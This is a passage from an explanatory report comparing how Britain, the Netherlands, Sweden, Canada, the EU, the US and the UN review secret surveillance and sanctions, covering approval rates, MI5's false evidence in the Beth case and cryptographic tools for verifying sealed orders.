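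The commissioners refused 13 requests in 2024, about 0.2 percent of the roughly 7,200 they could have refused, according to the commissioner's office (IPCO) in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight of the refusals were among the 3,036 requests to hack into particular devices or systems, and one was among the 3,059 requests for targeted interception, which includes wiretaps. In 93 cases the commissioners asked for more information before deciding, and they approved most of those requests once the applicant had supplied it or revised the request.

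That is an even lower refusal rate than the FISC's. But the British office also carried out 393 inspections in 2024. Members of its panel of outside technology experts joined some of them, including at MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The office is building a feature that will let a commissioner flag a warrant for inspection. A judge who doubted that MI5 would delete the engineer's calls to his lawyer could then have inspectors check whether it did.

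IPCO has found at least one breach itself. Its *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* mentions an error the office identified in how the Home Office signed warrants outside office hours in 2021. This was a paperwork fault, not a hidden program, and IPCO still depends heavily on agencies to report their own errors.

Inspectors also need money and access to documents, and ministers control much of both. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first refusal by any public authority, and the government didn't release them until September 2024. The Home Secretary, whose warrants the office reviews, also sets the office's budget and cut it by about 4 percent for 2025–26. The office warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

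A 2024 law created a warrant for searching datasets held by outside organizations. IPCO noted that auditing these searches might often be technically impossible, or unwise because spies don't want to leave a trail showing whom they are interested in.

### The Netherlands: a technologist on the panel

The Dutch review board TIB has three members, two with long experience as judges or in similar posts and one with technical expertise. As in Britain, a minister must approve a request first. The board then checks that the surveillance is necessary, proportionate to its purpose, as targeted as possible, and the least intrusive method that would work, and that the request meets the law's formal requirements. If the board finds that the minister's approval was unlawful, the intelligence service can't go ahead.

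Approvals usually last three months, so a long operation needs repeated approval. The board handles nearly 100 requests a week and decides about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's approval. In urgent cases a service can start on the minister's spoken permission, and the board rules afterwards. If the board rules against the surveillance itself, the service must destroy what it collected. The services used the urgent procedure for 2.9 percent of requests in 2025. The board found four of those uses unjustified but imposed no consequences.

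In 2025 the board rejected 206 of 4,615 requests, or 4.5 percent, up from 3.6 percent the year before. The services won approval for nearly 70 percent of the rejected requests after revising and resubmitting them, which left 60, or 1.3 percent of all requests, without approval. The board most often rejected requests because the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose. It particularly objected to surveillance of people and companies who were not suspected of anything but might have information about someone who was.

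The board said that more than a quarter of its rejections of the civilian service's requests were avoidable, because the service had left out information or a required explanation. It partly blamed the service's decision to do less legal checking of its own, so at least some of the rise in rejections came from worse requests.

One rejection from 2025 shows how technical knowledge can help a reviewer. The military service asked to hack a system but didn't describe the specific technical risks. The board already knew that such risks existed, and ruled that neither the minister nor the board could judge whether the hack was proportionate without a description of them. A judge who depends on the application would probably miss this kind of omission. But this is only one case, and the board may have known about the risks from earlier requests rather than from its technologist.

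The board also considers whether surveillance produces useful information. It has found that large-scale interception of internet cables has so far yielded too little relevant information for the amount of data collected, and it takes this into account when the services ask for renewals. A FISC judge reviewing a Section 702 certification has no comparable test to apply.

In a letter to parliament, TIB (2025) recalled that the services had found the 2017 law behind this system an obstacle. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 loosened its rules for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs. For some powers, the temporary law replaced the board's advance approval with binding supervision by a second body, the CTIVD, during and after the operation. It also let ministers appeal the board's rejections to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

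The defense minister won the first appeal in May 2025. The court found that the board had misunderstood what the minister's permission covered and how the service would reduce the data. The board can therefore wrongly refuse as well as wrongly approve, though only a minister can appeal. The board says it now has to write much longer rulings in case a minister appeals, which takes a good deal of the 17-person organization's time.

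Even this board sometimes helps the services get approval. In one case it would have had to reject the renewal of an operation that had run for years, because the service had applied under the temporary law. To avoid interrupting the operation during an appeal, the board suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead, and then approved that request. A critic could fairly compare this to the FISC's staff helping the FBI repair an application.

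### Sweden: someone in the room for everyone else

Sweden's Defence Intelligence Court rules on requests from the FRA, the signals intelligence agency, to intercept foreign communications. A judge sits with two specialist members, who must know about subjects such as intelligence work and privacy. Since 2009, a privacy representative has also taken part in reviewing permits. The role is similar to one American reformers wanted, for a lawyer who would attend without waiting for a judge's invitation.

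Försvarsunderrättelsedomstolen's *Årsredovisning avseende år 2025*, the court's annual report, describes the representative's task as watching over the interests of individuals in general. So, like an American amicus, the representative doesn't act for the person whose messages the FRA wants. The government appoints both the representatives and the specialist members to four-year terms.

A Swedish permit is more specific than a Section 702 certification. It must name the intelligence task, the cables or other channels the FRA may tap, and the search terms it may use, according to *Integritetsskydd vid signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet*, a report from the Swedish government to parliament. The court can add conditions to protect privacy. Nobody can appeal its decisions, including a representative who loses the argument.

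The court's annual report gives the cost of its premises and the chief judge's salary, but not the number of requests it received or refused. Some information about its work goes into a secret annex. The report concludes, from evidence readers can't see, that the court has helped protect people from improper intrusions. Sweden has tried roughly what the American reformers proposed, but outsiders can't learn from the court's report whether the approach changed any outcomes.

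### Canada: a commissioner who gives reasons

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner is a retired judge who works part time. He reviews permissions that ministers, or in some cases the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), give to CSIS and to the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals intelligence agency. *What the overseer saw* (2026), a Lux Ex Umbra blog post about his latest report, explains that these permissions take effect only if he approves them and last up to 12 months in most cases. Most cover a whole program or category of activity, so they resemble a Section 702 certification more than a wiretap order.

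The commissioner asks whether the minister's reasons are "reasonable", meaning justified, transparent and intelligible. In 2025 he ruled on 14 permissions, approving 13 in full and one in part, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). From 2021 to 2025 there was one outright refusal, in 2023, and several partial approvals.

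The partial approval of 2025 concerned categories of crimes that CSIS officers and their sources may commit, for example to keep their cover. The commissioner approved eight categories from earlier years and rejected a new one. The law rules out some acts, such as torture and obstructing justice. The minister had only repeated those limits, and the commissioner wanted an explanation of how they applied to the crimes in the new category. He also wanted the minister to consider the effect on institutions such as universities and the press.

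Canada's Intelligence Commissioner publishes his decisions, with secret details blacked out, and uses them to press the agencies for changes. CSE used to tell its minister that it "may" pick up information about Canadians by accident. After the commissioner's comments, it now writes that it "will". He also follows up on his earlier complaints in later decisions, so readers can see whether an agency did what he asked. The FISC can use its opinions in the same way, but they cover far less of its work.

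His most interesting decision punished CSIS for leaving something out. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years but didn't give him information about an incident in which it had kept data about Canadians for too long, so he approved only one year. CSIS had to come back in 2025 with the missing information, and in another application that year it included all the documents on a possible breach. Shorter approvals are a promising way to punish late disclosure, because they make extra work for the agency without ending the surveillance. The FISC has never really managed to punish late disclosure.

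The commissioner isn't entitled to see documents protected as cabinet secrets, even if the minister relied on them. He has pointed out that he can't fully judge a minister's reasons without seeing those documents.

### The judges whom CSIS kept in the dark

CSIS needs a warrant from a specially designated Federal Court judge for wiretaps and other intrusive searches. The judge hears the application in secret, may appoint an amicus, and must be satisfied that CSIS has reasonable grounds to believe it needs the warrant and that other methods have failed or probably would. CSIS obtained 100 warrants in 2025, a figure that excludes any refused applications. Canadian judges have caught CSIS breaking its duty of candor in three well-known episodes.

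The 2013 case began with a warrant to intercept, from inside Canada, the communications of Canadians abroad. CSIS didn't tell Judge Richard Mosley that it also planned to ask foreign agencies to intercept them. An earlier judge, who knew of that plan, had refused a similar request because he thought the court had no power to grant it. Mosley started asking questions after reading the annual report of CSE's watchdog, and he found that CSIS had deliberately left the plan out.

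In 2016 Judge Simon Noël of Canada's Federal Court ruled that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had unlawfully kept data about people who weren't suspected of anything. The service had collected the data under the court's warrants, and the practice had gone on for about ten years. The court learned of it only from the annual report of another watchdog, the Security Intelligence Review Committee.

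The third case began at a hearing in April 2018, when Justice Noël asked about payments that CSIS had made to someone involved in terrorism in return for information. The payments totalled less than 25,000 Canadian dollars over a few years, but paying a terrorist can be a crime. Gleeson (2020), in *Canadian Security Intelligence Services Act (Re)*, found that CSIS's own lawyers had concluded such operations were probably illegal. CSIS had approved them anyway and used the results in warrant applications without warning the court. It made further payments even after Noël had raised the problem.

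CSIS appealed, and De Montigny and Mactavish (2021), writing for the Federal Court of Appeal, overturned part of the ruling. They found no breach in the application before Gleeson, because CSIS had filed it to correct the earlier ones and had disclosed the facts. But the government admitted that it had failed in its duty in three other applications. The judges also held that CSIS didn't have to offer its lawyers' advice to the court, since an agency that expects to hand over such advice may stop asking for it.

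Noël's question is a limited counterexample to the American record, in which judges found none of the major breaches. The application had described the payments, so he only had to notice that they might be illegal. Others had noticed long before he did. According to Gleeson's ruling, the review committee had raised concerns with CSIS, and senior officials in two government departments knew of the problem by January 2017. Gleeson wrote that "only the Court was left in the dark". Canada had a watchdog that could inspect CSIS's files and a court that could refuse its warrants, but nobody made sure that the watchdog told the court about its concerns.

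Parliament responded partly by legalizing what the judges had objected to. In 2015 it let the court authorize surveillance abroad. In 2019, through Bill C-59, it gave CSIS rules for keeping large datasets and a way to authorize otherwise criminal acts. Public Safety Canada's *CSIS Federal Court Decision (En Banc)* (2020), a prepared government response to Gleeson's ruling, cited the same bill. Similarly, American officials who lost in the FISC went to Congress.

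But Bill C-59 also added new checks. It created the Intelligence Commissioner, who rejected a category of crimes in 2025 under rules the bill had introduced. It also replaced the Security Intelligence Review Committee with a broader watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which carried out the outside review that Gleeson had called for. NSIRA's later *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Lifecycle of Warranted Information* traced the data CSIS collected with one technology, from acquisition under a warrant to storage or disposal. A FISC judge has no independent body to send on such an inquiry.

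### The European test of 2021

On May 25, 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British and Swedish mass interception in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. It accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required what it called "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive, which need not be a court, must approve the operation at the start, when officials define its purpose and scope. The operation must also be independently supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

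Both countries failed, for nearly opposite reasons. The British case concerned the law before the double lock, when a minister alone approved warrants. Applications didn't have to describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person's email address without prior internal approval. The law also gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material. Britain's supervision and complaints tribunal counted in its favor.

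Sweden already had a court that independently approved surveillance in advance, and the European Court of Human Rights viewed it favorably. The judges objected mainly to the handling of complaints afterward, because the inspectorate that checked them also had a role in running the system and didn't give people reasons for its conclusions. Swedish law also lacked a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and didn't require officials to consider privacy before sending intelligence abroad.

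Sweden lost despite good judicial approval in advance, and Britain despite good review afterwards. The rulings don't establish that the double lock would pass, because the court didn't examine it. The test also concerns legal design rather than results, so a country could have all three safeguards in law and still staff them with people who never find anything wrong.

Germany's Constitutional Court had gone further in one respect in May 2020, when it ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications binds the foreign intelligence service even when it spies on foreigners abroad. The Dubai pump broker, who has almost no protection under Section 702, could therefore rely on a constitutional right against German surveillance. The court also demanded independent oversight with the power to make binding decisions, and the Independent Control Council began providing this oversight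 in January 2022. Its judges, who come from Germany's highest courts, approve important measures in advance, and a separate branch inspects the service's work.

### What the comparison can bear

| Reviewer | Who decides | Is there an opponent? | Who inspects afterwards? | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FISC | A judge | An amicus in some cases | Mostly the executive branch | 3 of 257 refused, 15 refused in part (2025) |
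| Britain | A senior judge, after a minister | No | The same office | 13 of about 7,200 refused (2024) |
| Netherlands | Two jurists and a technologist, after a minister | No | A separate body | 206 of 4,615 rejected, 60 for good (2025) |
| Canada's commissioner | A retired judge, usually after a minister | No | A separate agency | 1 of 14 refused in part (2025) |
| Canada's Federal Court | A judge | An amicus in some cases | A separate agency | 100 warrants granted (2025) |
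| Sweden | A judge and two specialists | A privacy representative | A separate inspectorate | Not in the court's public report |

The Dutch board clearly rejects a larger share of requests than the British commissioners do. Part of the gap comes from how refusals are counted, since a British commissioner who asks a question and then approves a revised request records no refusal. But even if all 93 British queries are counted as refusals, the British rate is only about 1.5 percent, a third of the Dutch rate. The gap is proportionally wider for requests that were never approved, at 1.3 percent in the Netherlands and at most 0.2 percent in Britain.

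The figures can't show whether the Dutch technologist explains the difference between the British and Dutch results, because the two systems differ in at least three other ways. The British figures include police requests, while the Dutch board sees only requests from the intelligence services. The Dutch board also tests each request more directly, and one of the services has been sending it carelessly prepared requests. The Canadian commissioner's record doesn't help explain the difference, because one of his decisions can cover a year of a whole agency's activity.

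The comparison also can't show whether it matters to have someone argue against surveillance requests, since Sweden is the only country in the table where such a person regularly attends. It can't show the value of binding decisions either, because all these reviewers can block surveillance.

The evidence about inspection is better, though it comes from only a few cases. In Canada, watchdogs with access to the agencies' files exposed two practices that the judges had missed, one of which had lasted a decade. In the third case, a watchdog saw the problem before the judge did. Inspection doesn't always uncover problems early, but it gives a reviewer a source of facts other than the official who wants the warrant. The inspector's findings must then reach the person who approves the next request.

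In Britain, one office both approves warrants and inspects how surveillance is carried out. Its inspectors may be reluctant to expose a bad warrant that their own colleagues approved, and a minister can weaken both checks by cutting a single budget. The Netherlands gives the two jobs to separate bodies, but both bodies want to merge, and the government appears to have agreed. A new law is due in 2028. If the merged body keeps counting first rejections, as the Dutch approval board does now, and records when each breach began and when it was found, comparing the Netherlands before and after the merger will test the British arrangement much better than any comparison between countries.

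## Complaints from people who cannot know they were watched

The reviewers in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada mostly act when an official asks for approval or an inspector opens a file. In other areas of public life, a wronged person can also start a review by complaining. The Ohio sales manager can't, because she doesn't know that the FBI read her email, and a court normally requires proof that somebody harmed her before it hears her case.

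If a court told anyone who asked whether an agency was watching them, a spy could ask every few months and treat a "no" as permission to carry on. So a state has to choose between requiring proof of surveillance, which almost nobody can get, and investigating complaints without proof but telling the complainant very little.

### The proof American courts demand

Amnesty International USA, other human rights organizations, lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 in July 2008, as soon as Congress had passed it. They regularly talked to people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had started flying to meetings to avoid talking by phone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four.

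Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a feared injury must be "certainly impending". For the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 rather than some other power, get the FISC's approval, succeed in the interception, and pick up the plaintiffs' messages. Alito thought this chain of events too speculative. Buying plane tickets didn't give the plaintiffs a right to sue either, because people can't create that right by spending money in response to a fear. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the minority that the surveillance was as likely as most future events that people predict using common sense.

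Breyer had the stronger argument about probability. In response to the worry that nobody could ever sue, Alito said that prosecutors had to notify defendants before using evidence from the program, and that those defendants could challenge it. The government's lawyers had assured the justices of this, but the Justice Department had never given a defendant such a notice. Donald Verrilli, who had argued the case for the government, then insisted within the department that it had no legal basis for withholding notice. The first notice went out in October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

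Beller (2022), in *401–Forbidden*, searched court dockets, opinions and news reports for every notice of surveillance under the 1978 act between 1990 and 2020. She found 401, in 222 cases. Only eleven mentioned Section 702. The program had more than 200,000 targets in 2019 alone, but most were foreigners who will never face an American court, so comparing the two numbers overstates the problem. The timing of the notices is better evidence. Six of the eleven were late notices in old cases, four of them to people already convicted, and Beller found none after mid-2018. She suspects that prosecutors avoid giving notice to protect the program from challenge.

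Defendants learn little from a notice. Xi Xiaoxing, a Temple University physicist whom the FBI arrested in 2015, got a single sentence saying that the government intended to use information from secret surveillance and searches. These notices omit when and why the surveillance began and whether the recipient was the target. The case against Xi collapsed after his lawyers saw the main evidence, a diagram of an unrestricted device that prosecutors had mistaken for a restricted one.

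A defendant who wants to challenge the surveillance itself must usually identify a false statement in an application that he isn't allowed to read. Appeals judge Ilana Rovner called this "virtually impossible". In 2014 a trial judge in Chicago ordered prosecutors to show an application to defense lawyers with security clearances, but the appeals court reversed her. Beller found that only half of the defense lawyers had tried to have the evidence thrown out.

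Even so, notice can lead to a ruling that years of secret review have not produced. One of the six late notices went to Agron Hasbajrami, the convicted man whose appeal led to the Second Circuit's 2019 ruling on searches of stored messages. In a decision released in January 2025, a trial judge held that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches in his case, though she allowed the evidence because agents had acted in good faith.

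### Three bodies that ask for less

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the US Data Protection Review Court accept complaints from people who can't prove anyone watched them. People who apply to the UN Ombudsperson have a related problem. They know the UN has put them on a sanctions list, but often don't know the evidence against them.

| | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Data Protection Review Court | UN Ombudsperson |
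|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Anyone who believes a British public authority used covert powers on them unlawfully | People in Europe, about data that went from there to the US | People and groups on the Islamic State and Al-Qaida list |
| What do they learn? | Whether they won | One fixed reply, whether they won or lost | Whether they are off the list, usually with reasons |
| Who argues for them in secret? | Nobody, though the tribunal sometimes appoints its own counsel | A special advocate | Nobody, though the Ombudsperson reports on their case |
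| What can follow? | Canceled warrants, destroyed records, compensation | Deleted data or an end to the collection | Removal from the list |
| Known successes | Four by the end of 2009, and several since | None | More than 50 people |

### Britain: a ruling without an admission

Complaining to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal is free, according to its website. Its members are serving judges and senior lawyers, and Singh, in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, calls it "in substance a court". The *Tribunal procedure* section of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requires every official to give the tribunal whatever documents it needs, including secret ones.

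The same section limits what the tribunal may tell a complainant. A person who loses learns only that the tribunal has made "no determination" in their favor. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes*, people whom nobody watched and people whom an agency watched lawfully both get this answer. A spy therefore learns nothing useful from losing. An innocent person who trusts the tribunal learns that it found nothing unlawful, but not whether MI5 has a file on them. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* quotes a rule that entitles complainants who win to a summary, including any findings of fact, unless secrecy prevents it.

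The tribunal can decide questions of law without the government confirming any surveillance, by asking both sides to argue in public on assumed facts. The judges might suppose, for example, that the NSA had given a campaign group's emails to Britain's GCHQ, and rule on whether that would be lawful. Then they check in secret whether it happened. In February 2015 this method led to the tribunal's first public ruling against the intelligence agencies. The judges held that GCHQ's arrangements for receiving American intercepts had been unlawful until the government disclosed the rules behind them during the case.

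The same litigation contrasts awkwardly with *Clapper*. In 2015 the tribunal told Amnesty International's London office that GCHQ had kept the office's intercepted messages for longer than the rules allowed, after first naming an Egyptian group by mistake. Two years earlier, Amnesty's American branch had lost in the Supreme Court because the court considered its fear of surveillance too speculative.

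But the tribunal doesn't investigate everyone who asks. After the February 2015 ruling, the campaign group Privacy International encouraged people to find out whether GCHQ had looked at their data. ITPro's *Tribunal will not automatically listen to unlawful spying claims* reports that 650 of them had to supply further evidence before the judges would consider an investigation. A person with no known connection to anything sensitive would struggle to do that, so people who can't know they were watched still face some of the old difficulty in complaining.

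Few complainants have won. In 2009 the tribunal received 157 new cases and found for one complainant, the fourth to succeed since it opened in 2000. As with approval rates, the low number could mean that agencies rarely broke the law or that the tribunal rarely noticed when they did. Many complaints presumably come from people who have never been of interest to any agency.

The tribunal's most serious finding against MI5 came in January 2023, in a case brought by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. It found that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019 because it lacked proper controls on how long it kept the data. Senior MI5 staff had known of the risk for years, and the Home Office had kept approving warrants without making adequate enquiries. The judges declared this unlawful but refused to cancel the warrants or make MI5 destroy the data, because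 they thought that would damage national security. The FISC has usually made the same choice when an agency already depends on the surveillance.

### How MI5 misled its overseers

In 2022 a woman known as Beth complained that MI5 had failed to protect her from a violent former partner, known as X. She was an unusual complainant because X had told her he was an MI5 informant. MI5 would neither confirm nor deny this, and argued that it had to keep to that policy even in a private hearing because informants rely on its promise never to reveal who they are.

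In June 2020 MI5's head of communications had already told a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, that X was an informant, hoping to keep X out of a broadcast. Yet in January 2022 a senior officer gave the High Court a written statement that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role. The officer had no direct knowledge of the calls with De Simone and had seen no records of them.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025) describes how the false account spread. Inspectors from IPCO, the office that also approves British warrants in advance, had worked out the truth from MI5's files. In their draft report of February 2023, they called the disclosure to the BBC "extraordinary". MI5 denied the disclosure in October, and again in December after the commissioner backed his inspectors. In March 2024 he gave way and changed the report. The tribunal's counsel had seen this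 correspondence in secret but felt unable to challenge IPCO's conclusion. Beth's lawyers, who would have had good reason to challenge it, were not allowed to see the correspondence. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled for MI5, partly because the High Court had accepted the same officer's evidence.

Beth formally had several layers of protection, but each relied on another. MI5 repeated to IPCO what it had told the High Court, the tribunal's counsel deferred to IPCO, and the tribunal deferred to the High Court. Adding reviewers helps much less than it seems to if they all get their facts from the same agency and trust one another's conclusions. Inspection worked better than the hearings, since only the inspectors reached the right answer, but they let MI5 talk them out of it.

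When De Simone told MI5 in November 2024 that the BBC planned to report the false evidence, government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its whole account. In December they listened to one of his recordings, and they soon conceded that the evidence might be wrong. According to the Divisional Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025), the judges learned the truth only because De Simone found his notes and recordings. They also found serious procedural flaws in MI5's investigations of itself. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* quotes their complaint that the facts seemed to have been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5".

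The tribunal set aside its 2024 ruling and issued new guidance that same month. When a fact is disputed, it will probably want to hear from the official who was there. An official who speaks for the whole agency should name the sources of the information and explain how it was checked. The judges also expect to consider sending IPCO on unannounced inspections to verify what an agency has told them. In an earlier case, inspectors visited a police force that claimed to hold no relevant records, interviewed its staff and searched its files. Such inspections are the most promising part of the guidance because they don't depend on the agency's candor.

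The Prime Minister ordered IPCO to investigate. It found that the officer who spoke to the BBC knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it, and that others at MI5 also knew (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). Lawyers had assumed that the people supplying the evidence understood their duty of candor, and never explained it to them. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight (Lawless, *MI5 lied to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*, 2026).

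By then MI5 had settled Beth's case, paying her damages and apologizing, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement*. The tribunal had not heard her claim, so no judge has decided whether MI5 should have protected her.

On November 3, 2026, the High Court decided not to bring contempt proceedings against MI5 or any of its officers because doing so would not be in the public interest. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) notes that the judges left the police free to pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. Green, in *Spies and judges*, criticizes the court's reasoning. The judges worried that a fine would take money from counterterrorism, but Green points out that courts fine water companies even though the companies could have spent the money on preventing pollution. He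 concedes that the court couldn't simply adopt IPCO's findings, some of which are in dispute. He doubts that prosecutors will consider a criminal case to be in the public interest after the judges decided that contempt proceedings were not.

The courts' failure to penalize anyone, even though De Simone's recordings made exposure certain in this case, weakens the incentive to tell the truth.

### An American court for Europeans

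The US Data Protection Review Court exists because European judges repeatedly struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States. In 2020, one of the EU Court of Justice's objections was that the American official responsible for handling Europeans' complaints wasn't independent and couldn't give orders to the intelligence agencies. President Biden responded with an executive order in October 2022, and the Attorney General set up the court by regulation.

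Suppose a pharmacist in Lyon suspects that the NSA has her emails. She can complain to the French data protection regulator without showing that anyone collected her data. The regulator passes the complaint to the civil liberties officer at ODNI, who investigates and can order a remedy. The pharmacist can then ask the court to review the result. Three of its judges study the file and choose a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, to argue for her interests. Every complainant who reaches the court gets an advocate, whereas the FISC appoints an amicus only in some cases. But the advocate isn't her lawyer and can't tell her what is in the file. He can send her written questions once officials have checked that they reveal no secrets.

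If the judges find a violation, they can issue a binding order for an agency to delete the pharmacist's emails or stop collecting them. Either way, she is told only that the review either found no violation or led to an order for "appropriate remediation", without confirmation or denial that anyone watched her. A British complainant who wins finds out, but the pharmacist won't unless the government later declassifies the information. She also has to decide whether to seek review by the court without knowing what the ODNI officer found.

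This design protects secrets very well, but outsiders can't tell whether the court often rules for complainants or never does. The European Commission's first review, in October 2024, found that no complaints had yet come through the system. People may see little point in complaining when they can't learn anything from the result. The court is also closed to most people affected by Section 702. The pump broker in Dubai can't use it because his country has no such arrangement with the United States, and the sales manager in Ohio can't use it either.

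Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the EU decision that relies on this system. He argued that the court isn't independent, since the executive branch created it and the Attorney General appoints its judges. The EU's General Court rejected his case on September 3, 2025, noting that the Attorney General can dismiss the judges only for cause and that neither the Attorney General nor the agencies may improperly influence their work. Latombe also objected that the United States collects some data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court replied that EU law requires only that a judge can review the collection afterward, which the new court can do.

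The second answer relies heavily on a court that had no known rulings. A later president could abolish that court by revoking the executive order, whereas only Congress could abolish the FISC. The General Court assessed the system as it stood when the Commission approved it in July 2023, so it didn't consider President Trump's later removal of most members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to review the complaint system every year. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

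### The United Nations: a sanctions list and secret evidence

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. Every member state then had to freeze his assets. The committee acted on information from governments, didn't show him the evidence, and gave him no hearing. Any of the Council's fifteen members, all of whom sat on the committee, could block his removal from the list.

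Kadi couldn't sue the Security Council, so he sued the EU, which had frozen his money to comply with the listing. The Court of Justice ruled for him in September 2008. It held that EU courts must check whether EU measures respect fundamental rights, even when those measures carry out a Security Council decision. It also found that the EU had violated his right to a defense by telling him nothing about the case against him. After the ruling, the UN Charter still required European governments to freeze assets that their own courts might order them to release.

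The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal from its sanctions list. At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the facts and arguments, and removal still needed the agreement of all fifteen members. In September 2010 the EU's General Court again ruled for Kadi, who had received a short summary of the allegations but none of the evidence. The court found that the new office was no substitute for a court. Nine months later the Council changed the rule that all members had to agree to a removal.

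Since June 2011, a person whom the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep the listing, or one of them asks for the full Security Council to decide. The old rule required all fifteen to agree to a removal. If each member independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting to keep a name, that would happen only about 21 percent of the time, while the chance of all fifteen agreeing to keep it would be practically zero. Real governments influence one another, so the true effect of the change is smaller, but one hostile government can no longer block a removal just by objecting. It has to take the dispute to the Council, where permanent members have a veto.

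The Ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from governments, then puts the allegations to the listed person, usually at an interview. The test is whether the information provides "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today. A person who helped Al-Qaida in 1999 can therefore get off the list by showing that he has since broken with it. Governments don't have to share classified evidence, although more than a dozen have agreed to. They have some reason to share it, because the Ombudsperson can't rely on evidence she hasn't seen.

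Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after a review by the Ombudsperson. The Court of Justice still ruled in July 2013 that the EU needed to substantiate at least one of the allegations against him and had substantiated none. In the office's first decade, the committee removed more than 50 people and more than two dozen companies and other groups after the Ombudsperson's reviews, and refused a smaller number of requests. It never overrode a recommendation to remove a name, and no member referred one to the Security Council.

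That record is far better for complainants than the British tribunal's, but it doesn't show that the Ombudsperson is stricter. Listed people know they have something to complain about, and many of the early listings were hasty decisions from the months after September 11, so any reviewer who wasn't very timid would have rejected some of them. The lack of overrides is stronger evidence, since powerful governments could have resisted and didn't. But they may have seen little to gain from defending old listings, or the Ombudsperson may have avoided recommendations that would provoke them.

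The office's independence is weaker than its record suggests. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract, without the job security of a judge, and depends on the UN Secretariat for staff and money. The Council can rewrite the office's powers whenever it renews them. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, and during that time nobody could recommend removing a name from the sanctions list. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who took over in 2018, resigned in 2021 and complained that the office lacked the institutional independence needed for a fair process.

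## Checking secret orders without reading them

The pharmacist in Lyon who complains to the Data Protection Review Court gets the same reply whether she wins or loses, so she has to trust that the judges did their job. Americans have to trust the FISC in a similar way. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) call this sort of problem a "verification dilemma", because proving a fact risks exposing a secret.

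Cryptographers have worked out a partial escape. Goldwasser and Park (2017) proposed a public record that would let anyone check whether hidden government actions followed the rules, even if the rules are hidden too. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a related system for ordinary criminal investigations and built its main parts. They suggest the FISC as a further use. (Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer, co-wrote all three papers.)

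The 2018 design grew out of a proposal by Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge who told emptywheel that nobody keeps statistics on most warrants. Smith had noticed that courts often forget to unseal orders after the secrecy period ends. He wanted every sealed order to have a public cover sheet with basic facts, such as the suspected crime and how long the secrecy lasts. But the public can't check a cover sheet against the order while the order is sealed.

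### Four tools

A commitment is like a sealed envelope that the judge leaves on public display. In the prototype, a computer joins the text of an order to a long random number and runs both through a standard formula, which produces a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the order, and the random number stops people from testing guesses about its text. The judge also can't find a different order that gives the same string. When the secrecy ends, the judge publishes the order and the random number, and anyone can rerun the formula to confirm that the order hasn't changed.

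An append-only log stores these strings with their dates. People can add entries but can't edit or delete old ones without detection. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes one common design, in which the operator regularly publishes a short fingerprint of the whole log. Changing any entry would change the fingerprint. Readers can also compare fingerprints with one another, which exposes an operator who shows different logs to different people.

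A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colorblind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and his daughter wants to convince him that they differ. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts, so after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. The proofs in the 2018 system replace this back-and-forth with a single short file.

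Secure multiparty computation lets people calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose three judges have issued 7, 4 and 9 orders. Each judge splits their figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of three appeals courts.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Judge's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 52 | −81 | 36 | 7 |
| Judge B | −15 | 60 | −41 | 4 |
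| Judge C | 20 | −33 | 22 | 9 |
| Sum | 57 | −54 | 17 | 20 |

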